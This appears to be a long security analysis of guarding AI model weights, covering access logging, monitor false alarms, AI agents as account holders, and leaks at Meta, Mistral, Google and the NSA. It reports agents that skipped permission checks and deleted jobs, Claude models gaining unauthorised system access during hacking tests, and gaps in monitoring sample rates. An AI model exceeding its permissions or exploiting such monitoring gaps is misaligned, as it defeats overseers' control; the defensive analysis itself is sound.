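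In explaining the change, Anthropic said its main concern with models at this level was that many people with basic scientific training might get help with biological or similar weapons. It thought they were more likely to get that help through a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, than through stolen weights. It argued that the relatively few employees capable of theft would not change the risk significantly. For models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, its concern was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

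The argument about biological weapons is weaker than the one about sabotage. Even if few employees could steal the weights, one of them could put them online for everybody. A jailbreak may be easier to find, but the company can fix it, whereas it cannot recall a leaked file. Anthropic's argument would be stronger if it could show that an employee with access was very unlikely to leak anything, but it did not estimate how likely a leak was or how many employees it had excluded.

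The number of people covered by the exclusion came up in an online discussion that included critics and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. One critic said that he and others he had asked had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but he put the number at 2,000 to 3,000 if it also covered staff at the cloud companies that host Claude. An Anthropic employee replied that most of the people covered worked at Anthropic, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners were authorised to access the weights. The employee had asked around but still did not know why the definition referred to systems that process the weights rather than to authorised access.

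He also defended excluding such people in principle. He argued that it is hard to protect anything from those authorised to use it, and that a company already has selfish reasons to keep that group small and well vetted, so a formal promise adds less than it would elsewhere. He added that Anthropic would not necessarily ignore a theft by someone in a group the standard left out. Two-party control supports this point, since it restricts the same people the standard excluded.

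A more serious objection in the discussion was that if a large share of Anthropic's technical staff could request access, an outside criminal who took over one of their accounts could request it too. Organised cybercrime groups often break in this way, and under the standard, Anthropic still promised protection against them. It could hardly claim to be highly protected against such groups unless its controls also worked when a request came from a legitimate account.

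This objection also shows that the exclusion made less practical difference than its wording suggests. A second approver, a short time limit and an output limit work in much the same way against a dishonest employee as against a thief. An employee does have advantages that a thief lacks, such as a colleague's trust and the ability to answer questions about the project convincingly. But if Anthropic kept its promise about criminals, it already had most of the protection it would need against a dishonest employee. The rest depended largely on how carefully the second approver read the request.

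## Logging and monitoring access by staff and AI agents

A second approver reviews a request before access begins, so they have to take the stated reason largely on trust. The security team needs a record of what the requester did with the weights to check that it matched that reason.

### One access event from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two checkpoints through a restricted interface. She logs in with her security key, a colleague approves the request, and she gets access for four hours. A useful record of the session lists her account and device, the reason she gave, the approver, the checkpoints she used, the code she ran, the start and end times, and the amount of data that left the server. The last item matters most for spotting theft, because a comparison might produce a 200-kilobyte table of results but should never need to send out 200 gigabytes.

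The server sends each entry to a separate log system while the session is still running. Software there compares the session with the researcher's earlier ones and those of her colleagues, and raises an alert if something looks unusual. A reviewer on the security team reads the record and contacts the researcher, preferably by phone or in person, since an intruder may control her account. If she has a good explanation, the reviewer writes it down and closes the alert. Otherwise the team suspends the account, preserves the logs and checks what else the account has done.

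These last steps can be quick, but only once somebody has noticed a problem. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use some of its models, but they did not get the weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a company report, Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had been able to reach one of its strongest models for about two weeks.

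### From a simple log to one that nobody can edit

RAND's requirements for logs and for the people who check them grow with each security level.

| Level | What the developer records | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Which account accessed the weights, and when | The security team, after a breach |
| SL2 | Every sensitive interaction, in a log that nobody can edit | A team on call at all hours, which reports severe breaches to the police |
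| SL3 | Also every approved copying of the full weights | Staff who read a sample of sessions, and software that looks for anomalies |
| SL4 | Also every physical entry to the site, with hardware protecting the monitoring logs | Software that raises an alert about anything outside a short list of known uses |

Investigators can use an SL1 log to see whose account opened the weights, but not what the person did with them. An intruder with administrator rights might also delete the entry. At SL2, RAND therefore calls for a "write-but-no-edit" system, which accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones. A common way to reveal tampering is to include in each entry the hash of the one before it, so that any later change to an entry creates a mismatch with the stored hash. The people whose access is logged should also not run the log.

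For SL4, RAND suggests sending the log through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, to a network with no other outside connection. An attacker who takes over the server holding the weights could still send false entries but could not reach earlier ones.

Protecting a log doesn't help if a system stops writing to it. Anthropic had a similar problem in another part of its safeguards. For eleven months, until April 2026, a setting switched off, for outside workers who give feedback on its models, the filters that block help with biological weapons. The same setting switched off the record of what the filters would have flagged, rud.is reports, so reviewers had no sign that anything was missing. Every server that holds weights should therefore write to the log regularly, and the log system should raise an alert when the entries stop.

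At SL3, the monitoring software looks for signs such as a sharp rise in the amount of data, unusually long connections, a jump in the number of connections, or outputs too large for a person to read. RAND also wants it to add up each user's activity across many sessions, and the activity of all users at the same time, because a theft may consist of many small steps. Staff also read some of the traffic in both directions, choosing sessions at random or because they look interesting.

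At SL4, the security team instead lists the few kinds of communication it understands, and anything else raises an alert. After investigating an unfamiliar case, the team either adds it to the list or treats it as a breach. RAND accepts that a developer may not be able to monitor all its systems this strictly. Doing so is realistic for a handful of servers that hold weights, but much less so for a research network where people try new things every day.

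### A day's wait before code changes

The software that gives people access to the weights may also write the log, so a developer has to protect that software as well. At SL4, RAND requires a wait of about a day before changes to this code take effect, which gives several people time to spot and block a malicious change.

The delay should rarely hinder urgent repairs. RAND's SL3 deadline for production systems is seven days, even for critical security updates. A developer that finds a flaw too dangerous to leave for a day can close the interface until the repair is ready.

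The wait only helps if someone reads the proposals. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used safety methods from industries such as aviation to study AI coding agents inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They questioned whether human reviewers could keep up with the volume of code changes. They also noted that reviewers judge one change at a time, so a long series of reasonable exceptions can loosen the rules without anyone deciding to. A developer can reduce both problems by keeping the interface's code short and regularly reviewing the access rules as a whole.

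### How false alarms swamp reviewers

Thefts of weights are rare and ordinary access is common, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the systems that hold the weights generate 100,000 log events a week, and one of them is part of a theft. The monitor flags 99 per cent of thefts, but also 1 per cent of innocent events. Then

share of alerts that are real = *md* ÷ (*md* + (*N* − *m*)*f*),

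where *N* is the number of events, *m* the number that belong to a theft, *d* the chance that the monitor flags a theft, and *f* the chance that it flags an innocent event. With these illustrative figures, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so only 0.1 per cent of alerts are real.

If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, 1,000 alerts a week would occupy more than eight people full time. RAND sets the SL3 security team at two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is larger, so checking alerts could take up a third of the smallest permitted team. Real capacity may be much lower. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers, according to rud.is. A team that could check only 50 alerts a week, and could not tell which were most serious, would probably miss the theft.

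| Monitoring arrangement | Alerts a week | Chance that a team checking 50 alerts finds the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 events, one monitor | About 1,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 events, plus a filter that removes 95% of false alarms and 10% of real ones | About 51 | 88% |
| 5,000 events, one monitor | About 51 | 97% |

Anthropic uses this kind of filter before cases reach its reviewers. The 88 per cent figure depends on the filter making different mistakes from the monitor. If both rely on similar AI models, they may miss the same things. A developer could also make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more real thefts.

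Reducing the number of events avoids this trade-off. Cutting events from 100,000 to 5,000 reduces false alarms as much as using a monitor that makes 20 times fewer mistakes. Short access lists, temporary permissions and a small number of interfaces all help keep the number down.

Having fewer users and fewer ways to reach the weights also makes normal behaviour easier to describe. If ten researchers use one interface, mostly during working hours, a large transfer at night stands out. The same transfer would be harder to spot among 500 people using a dozen tools around the clock, because somebody is always doing something unusual for a good reason. RAND makes a similar point about simple, locked-down laptops at SL4, which produce less of the harmless but odd activity that security teams have to investigate.

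One theft a week is a very pessimistic assumption. With one a year, reviewers would dismiss about 52,000 false alarms for every real one, and might well come to expect every alert to be false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a different task. Automated monitors had flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, but human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

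### Decoys and warnings to staff

A decoy, or honeypot, is a resource that exists only to attract intruders. In RAND's example, the security team puts a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has access to, and gets an alert if anyone opens it. Most employees do not know where the decoys are.

Decoy files cause few false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them. The main exceptions are programs that open files automatically, such as backup software or the developer's own scans for unregistered copies. The security team can exempt these programs from the alert if it monitors them another way.

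RAND lists decoys at SL3 and calls for high-quality, closely monitored ones at SL4, but reports that many experts consider them ineffective. It does not give their reasons. Decoys probably work mainly against outsiders who are still exploring the network, since a researcher who uses the real weights every week has no need to look for another copy. Decoys are worth having because they take few resources and can occasionally give a very clear warning, but a developer should not treat a lack of alerts as evidence that nobody has broken in. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used honeypots, but did not describe them.

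At SL3, RAND advises companies to tell staff that their use of the weights is monitored, to deter theft. At SL4, the developer also runs several monitoring systems that most employees cannot see, so staff know that monitoring exists but not exactly how it works. Monitoring can also reduce employees' trust in the company.

The security team needs a way to report what it finds even when the suspect is powerful. At SL4, RAND calls for clear instructions on whom to tell about suspected illegitimate access, including authorities outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved.

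### AI agents as account holders

Developers increasingly let AI agents write code, run experiments and manage computing jobs. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that it was using agents internally on a scale that its traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access had not been built for.

When staff run AI agents, a list of authorised people no longer shows how many users can act on the weights. If 100 researchers may use an interface and each runs 20 agents, the list has 100 names, but 2,100 people and programs can act. A developer also cannot estimate the risk by treating the agents as 2,000 extra employees. Agents that run on the same model with similar instructions vary less than employees do, so they may all make the same mistake on the same day.

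If agents use their owner's account, the log cannot show whether the person or one of the agents took an action. Each agent should therefore have its own identity, linked to the person responsible for it. The log should record the agent's model version, its task and any other agent that started this one. The link to a person also matters for two-party authorisation, because one of a researcher's agents could make a request and another could approve it. The log would then show two accounts, though only one person is behind both.

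Least privilege applies more strictly to agents than to people, because an agent usually has one narrow task. An agent that summarises test results needs to read those results but not the weights. An agent's permissions should never exceed its owner's and should expire when the task ends. An agent that starts other agents should be able to give them only permissions it already has.

Agents also do not need to hold the API keys for the services they use. A separate program can hold the key and make each call for the agent, so the agent cannot leak it. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its models for hacking abilities to keep API keys outside the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model works.

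Limits of this kind matter because agents can act faster than people can review their actions. Carlucci and colleagues found a monitoring delay of 30 minutes in the public documents behind their model company, and asked whether that was short enough given how fast agents work. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 actions in that time. At one gigabit per second, 225 gigabytes could be sent out before the first alert. Under the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour that RAND gave as an example for a research server, only 200 kilobytes could be sent out.

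Anthropic's engineers argued in May 2026 for limiting what an agent can do as well as supervising what it does. They were writing about customer products, where they had put most of their effort into sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing data, but the reasoning applies equally to agents inside the company. An agent with no route to the weights cannot expose them, even if its monitor is slow or makes a mistake.

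Someone still has to decide what each agent is allowed to access. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe in some detail the systems that enforce access rules, such as sandboxes and lists of approved commands, but do not identify who writes the rules or who has the authority to pause or restrict the use of agents. Companies may well have such people without disclosing it. A developer should at least be able to name them internally, because an agent's owner may be asleep when the agent goes wrong.

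### What Anthropic's monitoring of agents covers

Anthropic uses its own models to check records of internal AI use after the fact. These monitors look for misbehaviour in general, not only for attempts to reach weights. rud.is lists how much of each kind of traffic they examine:

| Internal traffic | Share examined | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | 100% | The model's output |
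| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | The model's output |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | The prompt and the output |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | The prompt and the output |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | The prompt and the output |

Concentrating on the most consequential actions makes sense, but the lowest sampling rates leave large gaps. If a task makes 100 requests and the monitor samples each one independently at a rate of 0.2 per cent, it has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing any of them. At 25 per cent, it is almost certain to see at least one. According to rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent.

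Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover all use of agents. In early 2026, it let a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks testing the monitoring system. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

Anthropic was not logging one employee's use of AI when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. rud.is reports that the company now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, although monitoring still does not cover every employee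 and every use of sensitive clusters.

People eventually notice when a file or job goes missing. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so without a log, they would be much less likely to discover a theft by accident.

### What changed in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company was testing the models' hacking abilities and mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. No weights were stolen, but the incidents showed that a company can hold records of a problem for a long time before anyone reads them. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed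 a similar failure.

Much of what Anthropic has since described as its security improvements came before July. In April, it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Of the changes that Anthropic lists, these bear most directly on the weights:

- fewer people and programs have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data;
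- computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default;
- internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate;
- the security team can see more of what happens on each machine as it happens.

The ban on outgoing traffic probably helps monitoring the most. When every permitted connection needs an explicit exception, the security team can check traffic against the list of exceptions, much as RAND recommends at SL4. The reduction in standing access is harder to judge, because Anthropic did not say how many accounts had such access before or how many still do. Its August risk report adds that privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour and cannot carry out sensitive operations from unapproved locations. But rud.is notes that Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten security controls it listed.

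After the incidents, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents running on its strongest models. It also built an automatic check for tests in which a model might try to leave its sandbox. When the check detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This largely removes the delay that makes after-the-fact monitoring weak against fast agents, but false alarms now interrupt legitimate work rather than only giving reviewers more to check. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

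According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, OpenAI set out its plans to improve security around such models a week before Anthropic did, and had already published an independent review by METR of its incident.

Staff who know they are monitored may decide not to steal, but a model that loses reward during training whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid being caught. Anthropic therefore modified the training version of its check so that it would not encourage this. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic said that improving its monitoring gets harder as models advance. This is a strong reason to keep most agents away from the weights altogether.

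## What leaks, thefts and the NSA's reforms show

Most of the support for short access lists, restricted interfaces and close monitoring comes from expert judgement and calculation. Real incidents would test these measures more rigorously, but few thefts of weights have become public. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that applies here. AI advances quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so people who act early may commit to measures that don't work, while those who wait may be left unprotected.

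### The public record in late 2026

As of mid-November 2026, no leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole a frontier model's weights. Two less closely guarded models leaked after their developers gave copies to outsiders. In autumn 2026, hackers also accessed weights at a hosting company.

That company, Fireworks AI, runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October, someone used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. Fireworks at first reported no evidence of access to models, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). On 9 November, it said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*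 (杨, 2026) describes the models as unfinished weights. It is unclear how complete the models were, or whether the hackers kept usable copies.

A second breach followed on 24 October. The hackers got in through an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. A customer that stored weights with Fireworks therefore also depended on a company it may never have heard of. Fireworks has since removed unnecessary permissions, closed network routes and moved some training to an isolated environment.

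The hackers were probably after keys to AI services rather than model weights. Fireworks linked the breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals steal such keys and resell the access, leaving the victim with the bill. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 affected platforms between October and early November, Infobae reports. In one case Wiz traced, the thieves tested a key within 30 minutes of obtaining it. Four days later they started using Amazon's Bedrock service, making about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, of which about 90 per cent succeeded.

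Reducing the number of copies does nothing to prevent this kind of theft, because the weights stay where they are, but short-lived keys do help. In 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's xAI accidentally published a key that gave access to at least 60 private models, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). A security company alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. A key that expired after a day would have prevented almost all of that exposure.

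The market for stolen access may be another reason for the lack of known weight thefts. Criminals who steal weights still have to find chips to run them, whereas a stolen key lets them use the victim's chips. Ordinary criminals may leave weights alone because access is easier to sell, regardless of how well developers guard the files. This explanation would not apply to a state that wanted the model itself.

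### How LLaMA reached the public

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights each, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights for non-commercial research to applicants it approved case by case, including academics and people in government, civil society and industry laboratories. Approved applicants could download the files.

About a week later, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the models from other users' computers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then it could not reverse the leak. It continued to give approved researchers access. Within days, programmers were running a quantised version of the smallest model on an ordinary laptop.

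The files were small by the standards of later frontier models. At two bytes per weight, the largest model takes up 130 gigabytes and all four take up about 236, which fits on a portable drive. No one had to break into Meta's systems, so a better-protected central store would have made no difference. Meta gave every approved applicant a complete copy, and only the licence barred them from passing it on.

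A restricted interface would have helped most. Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers query the models, fine-tune them or run approved code there. Meta would have had to provide the computing power, and researchers would have had less freedom. A separate watermark in each recipient's copy might also have discouraged the leak.

Approving fewer people would have lowered the risk, though perhaps not by much. The approval process was meant to check that applicants were genuine researchers, but a genuine researcher might still have shared the files. Many academics believe that models should be open to everyone, and some might have seen sharing the files as a service to science.

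### A customer's copy of a Mistral model

On 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Other users noticed that it performed unusually well and its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Three days later, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked the model.

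Mensch described the model as an old one that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed quite openly to a few selected customers. The leaked version was quantised and watermarked. Mensch did not explain how Mistral had traced the leak, though the watermark may have helped. He made no serious attempt to get the files removed, and suggested instead that the uploader might credit Mistral.

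Quantisation made this leak easier by shrinking the file. The model's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each but about 44 gigabytes at five bits each.

Two controls could have kept the file from the employee. Mistral could have kept the weights and run the model itself, giving the customer access through an API. If the customer needed to run the model on its own machines, Mistral could have used confidential computing to release the weights only to approved software. In early 2024, that would have been a demanding way for a young company to protect an old model. Mistral's choice to distribute it freely may have been reasonable, since the leak seems to have done little harm.

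Both leaks support the idea that each extra holder of a full copy adds risk, especially if that holder is outside the company. They provide much less evidence about whether a developer can prevent thefts by cutting its internal access list from 500 people to 20, because neither leaker had to get past a second approver or an output limit, and neither developer treated losing the model as unacceptable.

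### What insiders took from Google and xAI

Court cases show that employees of AI companies have taken secrets, though the best-documented case does not involve weights. US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, in March 2024. According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, beginning in May 2022, while secretly working with two technology companies in China. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

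The files described the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its models. Ding copied text from internal documents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. The indictment says this helped him avoid immediate detection.

This method would not work for a terabyte of weights, but it works well for design documents, because even a few megabytes of them can be very valuable. An output limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would let through a typed document of more than 100 pages every hour. Compartmentalisation is the relevant defence for such documents. Ding needed many of them for his job, so a shorter access list for weights would have made no difference.

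In December 2023, Google noticed that Ding was uploading files from China, and he assured an investigator that he did not intend to leave. After he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Only then did it search the records it already had of his earlier network activity and find the uploads, which had begun about 19 months before. A colleague had also scanned Ding's badge at an office entrance while he was in China, making it look as though he was at work. This is a small example of why two-party rules need people who question requests from someone they know.

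xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop before leaving to join OpenAI. It described them as trade secrets about its technology, which is too general to show whether weights were among them. These are one party's claims in a civil suit, so they carry less evidential weight than the Google conviction. They do suggest that the period around a resignation deserves attention. A developer could end an employee's access to weights as soon as they give notice, and review what they did in the weeks before.

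### The NSA's plan to cut its administrators

The closest thing to a test of a shorter access list comes from outside AI, at the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator for the agency, gave journalists classified documents about surveillance. Administrators maintain computer systems, so they often have access to far more data than they need to read.

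On 8 August 2013, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a conference in New York that the agency was cutting its system administrators "by about 90 percent" (Equipo Nizkor, *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access*, 2013). ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* reported a cut from 1,000 people to 100. Alexander expected automation to replace them. He said the agency had used people to transfer data and secure networks when machines were probably better at it, according to The Washington Times (2013). Theatrum Belli, a French defence website, reported that he was also considering requiring two people to be present for access to some data.

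Schneier (2013), in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, doubted that anyone could automate 90 per cent of an administrator's job or that doing so would improve security. He argued that an agency with so many computers would always need thousands of trusted people to run them. Automation also concentrates power in whoever controls the automated system. If one administrator can change a thousand machines with a single command, cutting staff by 90 per cent may not reduce risk by as much.

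### What the auditors found

The planned cuts belonged to Secure the Net, a programme with 40 parts. The agency's director wanted all of them finished by June 2015, and that month the NSA told Congress it had completed 34. Auditors then examined seven they considered especially important for controlling access, and visited four sites. They reported their findings in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The public saw a censored version in 2017.

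| Planned reform | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Give administrators different levels of access for different tasks | Done |
| Count the administrators and remove access they do not need | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users not covered |
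| Monitor privileged users with software | Not fully in place |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | No reduction; the number rose after the first count |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | No reduction; the number rose over the following year |

Four of the seven reforms were therefore at least partly in place, as FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) noted, but the NSA had failed to reduce the number of privileged users or the number of people allowed to use removable media. Privileged users, including system administrators, have more access than normal work requires. People allowed to use removable media can carry copies out of a system. They resemble the employees whom RAND would allow to make full copies of weights, a group it caps at 20.

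The NSA's records listed the cut in privileged users as complete in July 2013, a month before Alexander's speech. But the agency had not known how many privileged users it had. It had counted them on a spreadsheet that it no longer had, and could not show the auditors figures from before or after the supposed cut. It had removed one group's access and made its members reapply with a reason. The NSA reported the resulting count as the reduction, but the Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the agency should have used it as the starting point for one.

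The same thing happened with removable media. The list of people authorised to use it had become corrupted before the programme began, so officials guessed how many there were. In early 2014 they made everyone apply again and received fewer requests than they had guessed. They declared the work finished, but the number of approved people then rose for the next 12 months.

The audit contains no evidence that the NSA made Alexander's 90 per cent cut, but it does not rule the cut out. The government blacked out all the relevant figures. Privileged users include more than system administrators, so the number of administrators could have fallen while the total rose. Even so, the steady rise in privileged users makes it hard to believe that far fewer people could reach sensitive systems.

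The part of the two-person rule that the auditors examined covered only entry to computer rooms, so it did not apply to administrators who logged in from their desks. A developer that copied this rule would still need to require a second person's approval for access over the network, which is the kind Anthropic describes.

The NSA's managers defended their progress as a "good news story". They said they had acted urgently after a serious breach, while running a vast network whose needs changed every day, and that no agency could eliminate the risk from insiders. The auditors agreed with the last point and accepted that the agency had reduced some risks. Their main objection was that it had acted without a plan or a way to measure progress. The NSA did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, almost three years after the programme started.

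The audit is a strong argument for AI developers to count the people with access before reducing their number. The NSA, which specialises in secrets, announced a large reduction, recorded it as complete and then could not show that it had happened. Anthropic's 2026 statement about reducing standing access has the same gap. Access at the NSA also grew again, which suggests that developers should set a fixed limit and check it regularly. People will keep asking for access for good reasons, and each request looks harmless by itself.

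### How much the record can prove

The NSA's experience is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to shorten an access list than of the effects of shortening it. The agency never demonstrably reduced the number of people with access, so nobody can compare leaks before and after a reduction.

Even a successful cut would have been hard to judge, because insiders can go unnoticed for years. On 27 August 2016, two days before the date of the audit, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had taken secret material home over about two decades. A count of known leaks in 2015 would not have included him. Investigators seized around 50 terabytes of data from him, not all of it classified, and he later pleaded guilty.

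The same problem affects the apparently clean record of frontier developers. Suppose each developer has a chance *p* of losing its weights in a year, and a theft becomes public with probability *d*. If the years are independent, then over *N* developer-years

chance of no publicly known theft = (1 − *pd*)ᴺ.

Take five developers over four years, so that *N* is 20. The table compares a high risk of theft with a low one.

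| Yearly risk of theft | Chance of a clean record if every theft becomes public | Chance of a clean record if one theft in four becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 60% |
| 2% | 67% | 90% |

If every theft became public, a clean record would be about five and a half times as likely under the low risk as under the high one. If only a quarter did, it would be just one and a half times as likely, so the record would barely help to tell good security from bad. These figures are illustrative, but *d* is probably well below 1. A developer may not notice a theft, and a state that stole weights would have no reason to publish them. Companies may also keep quiet about breaches they discover. In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details about the company's technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public.

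This bias also skews which cases are known. LLaMA and Miqu are famous because the people who leaked them posted them publicly, so careless or idealistic outsiders look like the main danger when they may only be the most visible one.

There is no proper comparison group either. A developer with a short access list probably also spends more on security, vets its staff more carefully and attracts more capable attackers. Whether it suffered fewer or more thefts than a competitor, nobody could tell from that whether the short list had worked.

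The comparison with the NSA is also limited because slowing a thief down protects model weights more than it protects files like the NSA's. The contractor in the Department of Defense Inspector General's account took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, or roughly 5,000 a day. Each document could be valuable by itself, so if he had been stopped after 1 per cent, he would still have taken 15,000 potentially valuable documents. But RAND doubted that 1 per cent of a model's weights would be useful to anyone.

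Access lists should also be easier to shorten at an AI developer. Analysts have to read intelligence reports to do their jobs, while few people who work with a model need the weights file. But the size of the file helps only against theft over a network. Martin's 50 terabytes would hold 50 copies of a one-terabyte model, and a cap on network traffic wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

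Developers could produce better evidence than a count of known thefts. A developer could give testers the accounts of ordinary researchers, ask them to try to take a harmless file as large as the weights, and repeat the exercise after reducing access. It could also record how many unregistered copies of the weights each search finds. These tests would not reproduce the patience of a foreign intelligence service, but they would allow a comparison between more and less access, which the historical cases do not.

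## What the restrictions cost in research and operations

Past incidents do not show how much theft a shorter access list prevents, so a developer has to weigh an uncertain benefit against the disruption to its work. That disruption varies greatly between activities. A researcher studying a model's internals may need new software or a seat in an isolated room, while an engineer restarting a training run may need only a quick approval. RAND expected productivity and convenience to suffer much more at SL4, but did not estimate how much time staff would lose.

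### Interpretability and debugging

Interpretability researchers and engineers looking for faults probably lose the most, because they often cannot say in advance what they will need to see. Popular software for this work does not work with any of RAND's restricted interfaces, so developers have to rebuild it or do the work in an isolated room.

Rebuilding the software is difficult because it depends on many outside components. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that machine learning software is less secure than most, partly because everyone is rushing to market. The documentation for some widely used tools says they are not meant for secure environments. At SL4, only applications that have passed a thorough security review may run on devices with access to the weights. RAND doubted that popular machine learning platforms would pass, and expected securing or replacing them to take very significant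 effort. Researchers would also have to wait for a review whenever they wanted a new tool.

Output limits also slow this work down, although better software can help. Nevo gave the example of a researcher who wants a chart of a statistic about the weights. At his suggested limit of 100 bits a second, a 200-kilobyte image would take almost four and a half hours to leave the server. If the server sent only the chart's 500 data points, at eight bytes each, the transfer would take about five minutes, and the researcher's own computer could draw the chart.

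Even a five-minute delay matters when each result suggests the next question. A researcher who spends ten minutes on each chart could study 48 in an eight-hour day if each appeared instantly, but only 32 if each took five minutes to arrive.

It is unclear how much interpretability research needs unrestricted access. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some people say certain kinds do, but that others dispute this. He suggested that a developer might offer its staff 50 reviewed interfaces, which would allow far more than asking the model questions. However, some employees he interviewed had complained about being limited to approved code. Their complaints don't show how much work they would lose, but a developer should take them seriously, because researchers may stop trying experiments that are too much trouble to arrange, including some that might reveal that a model is dangerous.

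### Training, fine-tuning and evaluation

During training, the main cost of a delay is idle chips. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. If it crashes once a day and approving each restart takes half an hour, the developer loses about 2 per cent of its training time and wastes $10,000 a day.

A developer can avoid most of this loss. Restarting a run from a checkpoint does not require anyone to copy the weights, so the security team can approve the procedure in advance and let software run it. People then need to approve only unusual repairs and changes to the code. These become slower at SL5, because RAND would limit outside connections to uses critical for production. An engineer who needed to work on the isolated network for any other reason would have to do so on site.

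Fine-tuning and evaluation involve more separate access requests because researchers work with many checkpoints. A researcher with several experiments under way can work on another one while waiting, but if a release depends on a final safety evaluation, a day's delay in starting the evaluation may postpone the release by a day. Approvers should therefore handle requests in order of urgency rather than arrival.

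### How approval delays add up

A simple calculation shows how these waits add up:

researcher-days lost per week = *R* × *d* × *b*,

where *R* is the number of requests per week, *d* the average delay in working days, and *b* the share of the waiting time in which the researcher cannot do other useful work.

All the inputs here are assumptions. Suppose 100 researchers make two requests each per week, so that *R* is 200. If approval takes half a day on average and researchers cannot use 30 per cent of that time, the group loses

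200 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 30 days a week,

or 6 per cent of its 500 working days. The result changes a great deal with the other two inputs:

| Average delay | 10% of the wait is lost | 30% is lost | 80% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2.5 days a week | 7.5 | 20 |
| Half a day | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Two days | 40 | 120 | 320 |

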